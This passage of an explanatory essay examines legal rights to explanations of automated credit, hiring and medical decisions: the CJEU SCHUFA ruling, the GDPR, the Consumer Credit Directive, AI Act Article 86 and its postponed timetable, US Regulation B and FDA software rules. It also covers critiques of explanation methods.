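
An earlier German case allowed CK to claim these rights against the credit agency, even though the phone operator had refused her. In that case, a lender turned down a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, an agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the decisions.

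The CJEU (2023) reasoned that if the agency's score did not count as a decision, nobody would have to explain it. The agency would owe no explanation, and the lender generally doesn't have the information to give one. The court therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

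The ruling also restricts scoring itself, because the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The German court seriously doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

The ruling implies that an automated decision doesn't become a human one because a person passes the score on. If a bank employee types each applicant's score into a form and refuses everyone below 60, the agency's score determines the outcome, even though the employee's name is on the letter. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but there seems to be little reason to exempt a bank that produces the score in one department and sends it to another.

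The CJEU set no numerical threshold for when someone "draws strongly" on a score. The rate at which a bank officer refuses low-scoring applicants is useful evidence but can mislead. If she refuses 98 of 100, she may be copying the score, or she may have read each file first and independently reached the same conclusion. The bank can show which is true only if it recorded her view before she saw the score. If she refuses only 60, she is evidently considering something besides the score, and her applicants may have weaker rights under the GDPR because her decisions are no longer fully automated. The same reasoning would apply to nurses and analysts who relay a model's assessments, if the person they report to almost always does what the model suggests.

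### Three European rights

Two newer laws apply to some decisions in which a person plays a real part. The Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers, and the AI Act covers uses that the EU lists as high-risk, including recruitment.

| Law | What triggers the right | What the person can ask for | Who must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | Whoever makes the automated decision, including an agency with a decisive score |
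| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The lender |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The organisation that uses the system |

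The credit directive is the easiest to invoke because, as Górski points out, automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment. The officer who refuses 60 of 100 low-scoring applicants therefore owes each of them an explanation, even if she considered each case carefully. The rules have applied since 20 November 2026. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), they also let a borrower give her own view, ask for a person to step in, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

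Article 86 adds little for borrowers because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the credit directive displaces it in credit scoring. Article 86 should matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at a program's ranking. The GDPR may not help her, since a person made the decision.

It's unclear how much the recruiter must tell her. Suppose he writes that a program ranked 300 applications, that he read the top 50 and that hers came 212th. This describes the program's role quite well but doesn't explain her rank. She could argue that the reasons for the ranking were among the "main elements of the decision", because the ranking kept him from reading her application. The CJEU's ruling for CK would support her, although it interprets a different law. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikos and Ausloos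 examine disputes across the EU and argue that questions raised by the GDPR right will return under the AI Act.

Article 86 gives most patients no right to an explanation. It covers only the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and a program that reads scans is generally high-risk under a separate rule for medical devices.

### When Article 86 applies

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The amended *Article 113* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*,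 which takes them from the EU's consolidated text. People therefore appear to have had the right in Article 86 since August 2026.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. An employer could argue that no hiring program is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the duty to explain does not yet apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article itself if they had wanted to delay it. The employer's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the article requires a system to be both high-risk and on the list. If someone brings a case before December 2027, a court may have to decide.

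Even if the applicant wins, the employer may have little to tell her, because the rule that makes vendors supply the information needed to interpret a system's output has also been postponed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems already in service on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A company that installs a hiring program in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 for years, though the position of public authorities is less clear.

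### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before deep learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to specific reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

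In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in two circulars that a lender can't avoid this duty by claiming that its model is too complex to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, while the duty in the statute remained. The withdrawal therefore didn't exempt lenders, and one that said its network was too complicated to explain would still have failed to give specific reasons.

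A lender that uses a neural network needs a way to find those reasons, and a true reason may be poor advice. Suppose an applicant with a low income and a short residence applies to the lender in the earlier example, whose model approves scores of at least 0.5. Her score is 0.2, and the average is 0.5. SHAP attributes −0.225 of the difference to her income and −0.075 to her residence, so the lender could truthfully give both as reasons. But if she stays at her address for years and applies again on the same income, her score will rise only to 0.3 and the lender will refuse her again. American law requires the lender to give its reasons, but it doesn't require the lender to explain how she could get the loan.

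States are adding their own duties to explain. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires explanations of consequential decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which usually include software that diagnoses patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the software must be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. This rule doesn't require companies to explain their software's recommendations, but software that meets all the conditions avoids FDA regulation as a device.

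Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidney function is below the limit in a published guideline. If it shows the test result and the guideline, the physician can check both and reach her own conclusion. A network that reads the same record and displays only "high risk: 0.83" gives her nothing to review. The sepsis alerts at Duke came without reasons, so they seem to fail this condition too.

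Adding a feature attribution might not be enough. If the network's explanation is "lactate: +0.2", the physician can confirm the lactate result, but she can't tell why it should add 0.2 rather than 0.02, so she would have to take that number on trust.

The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads chest X-rays remains a medical device however good its explanations are. That seems sensible because heat maps have been unreliable in tests.

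Congress took roughly the same view as Fok and Weld, that the user's ability to verify the advice is what matters. The weakness is that the exemption depends on whether the software enables a physician to verify its advice, and the experiment with ChestAId suggests that she may not do so even when she can.

### The company that must explain and the company that knows

Most lenders, employers and hospitals buy at least some of their models, so the company that owes an explanation often lacks the information to give one. The SCHUFA ruling solves this for the GDPR by placing the duty on the agency that calculates the score. The Consumer Credit Directive, the AI Act and American credit law instead place it on the lender or employer.

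A borrower may therefore need two explanations. Suppose an agency gives her a score of 55, and the bank refuses her because it requires 60 and she also has another loan. The agency can explain the score but may not know about the threshold or the other loan, while the bank knows about both but can't say what lowered the score. If the score was decisive, she can ask the bank for an explanation under the credit directive and, if she knows the agency exists, ask the agency under the GDPR. If the score was one factor among several, the agency may not have to explain it under the GDPR, and she depends on what the bank can find out.

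Górski adds that several companies may share the work of building and running a model, and each may understand only its own part. Poor understanding of a system can lead to harm, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials relied on opaque risk scores that contributed to discrimination against families, and they could justify their decisions only by pointing to the computer's output.

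Before buying a score, a bank can protect itself with a contract that requires the agency to give reasons for each case and answer follow-up questions within a set time. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a small employer that rents a popular hiring program will have to accept the vendor's terms.

Even the vendor may be unable to explain its model reliably, since explanation methods often disagree. The CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse, so the vendor can either use a simpler model, pay to test its explanations, or send out explanations it can't vouch for. The last option is the cheapest, and an applicant would seldom notice.

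### Whether a lawful explanation is useful

Górski calls the likely result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply with transparency rules on paper but recipients learn nothing they can use. He argues that explanation software mainly helps developers find bugs. In earlier research he cites, people shown text with passages marked by such software were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found the explanations very different from their usual reasoning. If lawyers struggle with these explanations, most loan applicants probably will too, though the research didn't test them.

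General information about a model can be just as unhelpful. Górski notes that a model may give income half the weight overall, while one applicant's refusal depended on her credit history. A Dutch appeal court ruled in 2023 that a company only has to disclose the general weights. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's later ruling, which gives people a right to an explanation of their own result.

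*An Uninterpretable Right* calls the European rights reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are so different. Freiesleben and colleagues, who showed that standard explanations can't prove a decision wrong, argue that sending such an explanation should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. They go further than either CJEU ruling, since they read a person's right to give her point of view as a right to submit new evidence and think an explanation could include letting her try other values in the model.

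Górski's own remedy is to ask for a justification. He writes that a judge must give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, though nobody expects her to report which of her neurons fired. If she relied on an expert, she can't simply say that the expert decided. In the same way, a bank should say which facts about the borrower it considered and why they are legitimate grounds for refusing her. The credit directive helps because it requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's finances.

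A justification would be easier to read, and it would force the bank to defend its grounds. But the bank could write a respectable justification that has nothing to do with how the model reached its score. Although a judge's stated reasons may also differ from her real ones, the losing party can appeal to a court that considers the case afresh. A borrower has no comparable remedy unless the review that the credit directive promises is a real reconsideration. A justification alone would also not meet the CJEU's demand for the principles "actually applied". The bank should state both which data drove the result and why it was entitled to rely on them.

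The best argument for the existing rights is that even a crude explanation can reveal wrong data. If a bank has mistyped an applicant's income and cites low income as the reason for refusing her, she can tell that something is wrong even if she doesn't understand the model. Freiesleben and colleagues list other such errors, including duplicate entries in a credit history and a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. The person affected usually can't see these errors, because she knows only the information she supplied herself. In CK's case, the agency's disclosure was inadequate, but it still revealed that the score she had received didn't match the refusal.

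People can find such errors through their right to see their data, even without an explanation. But a credit file can contain hundreds of entries, and an explanation shows the applicant which ones to check first. It can do this without a complete account of the model, so Górski's charge is too sweeping. However, the explanation must identify the right data. If the bank refused her because of another person's court record but its letter gives her income as the reason, she will check her payslips, find them correct and conclude that the bank was right.
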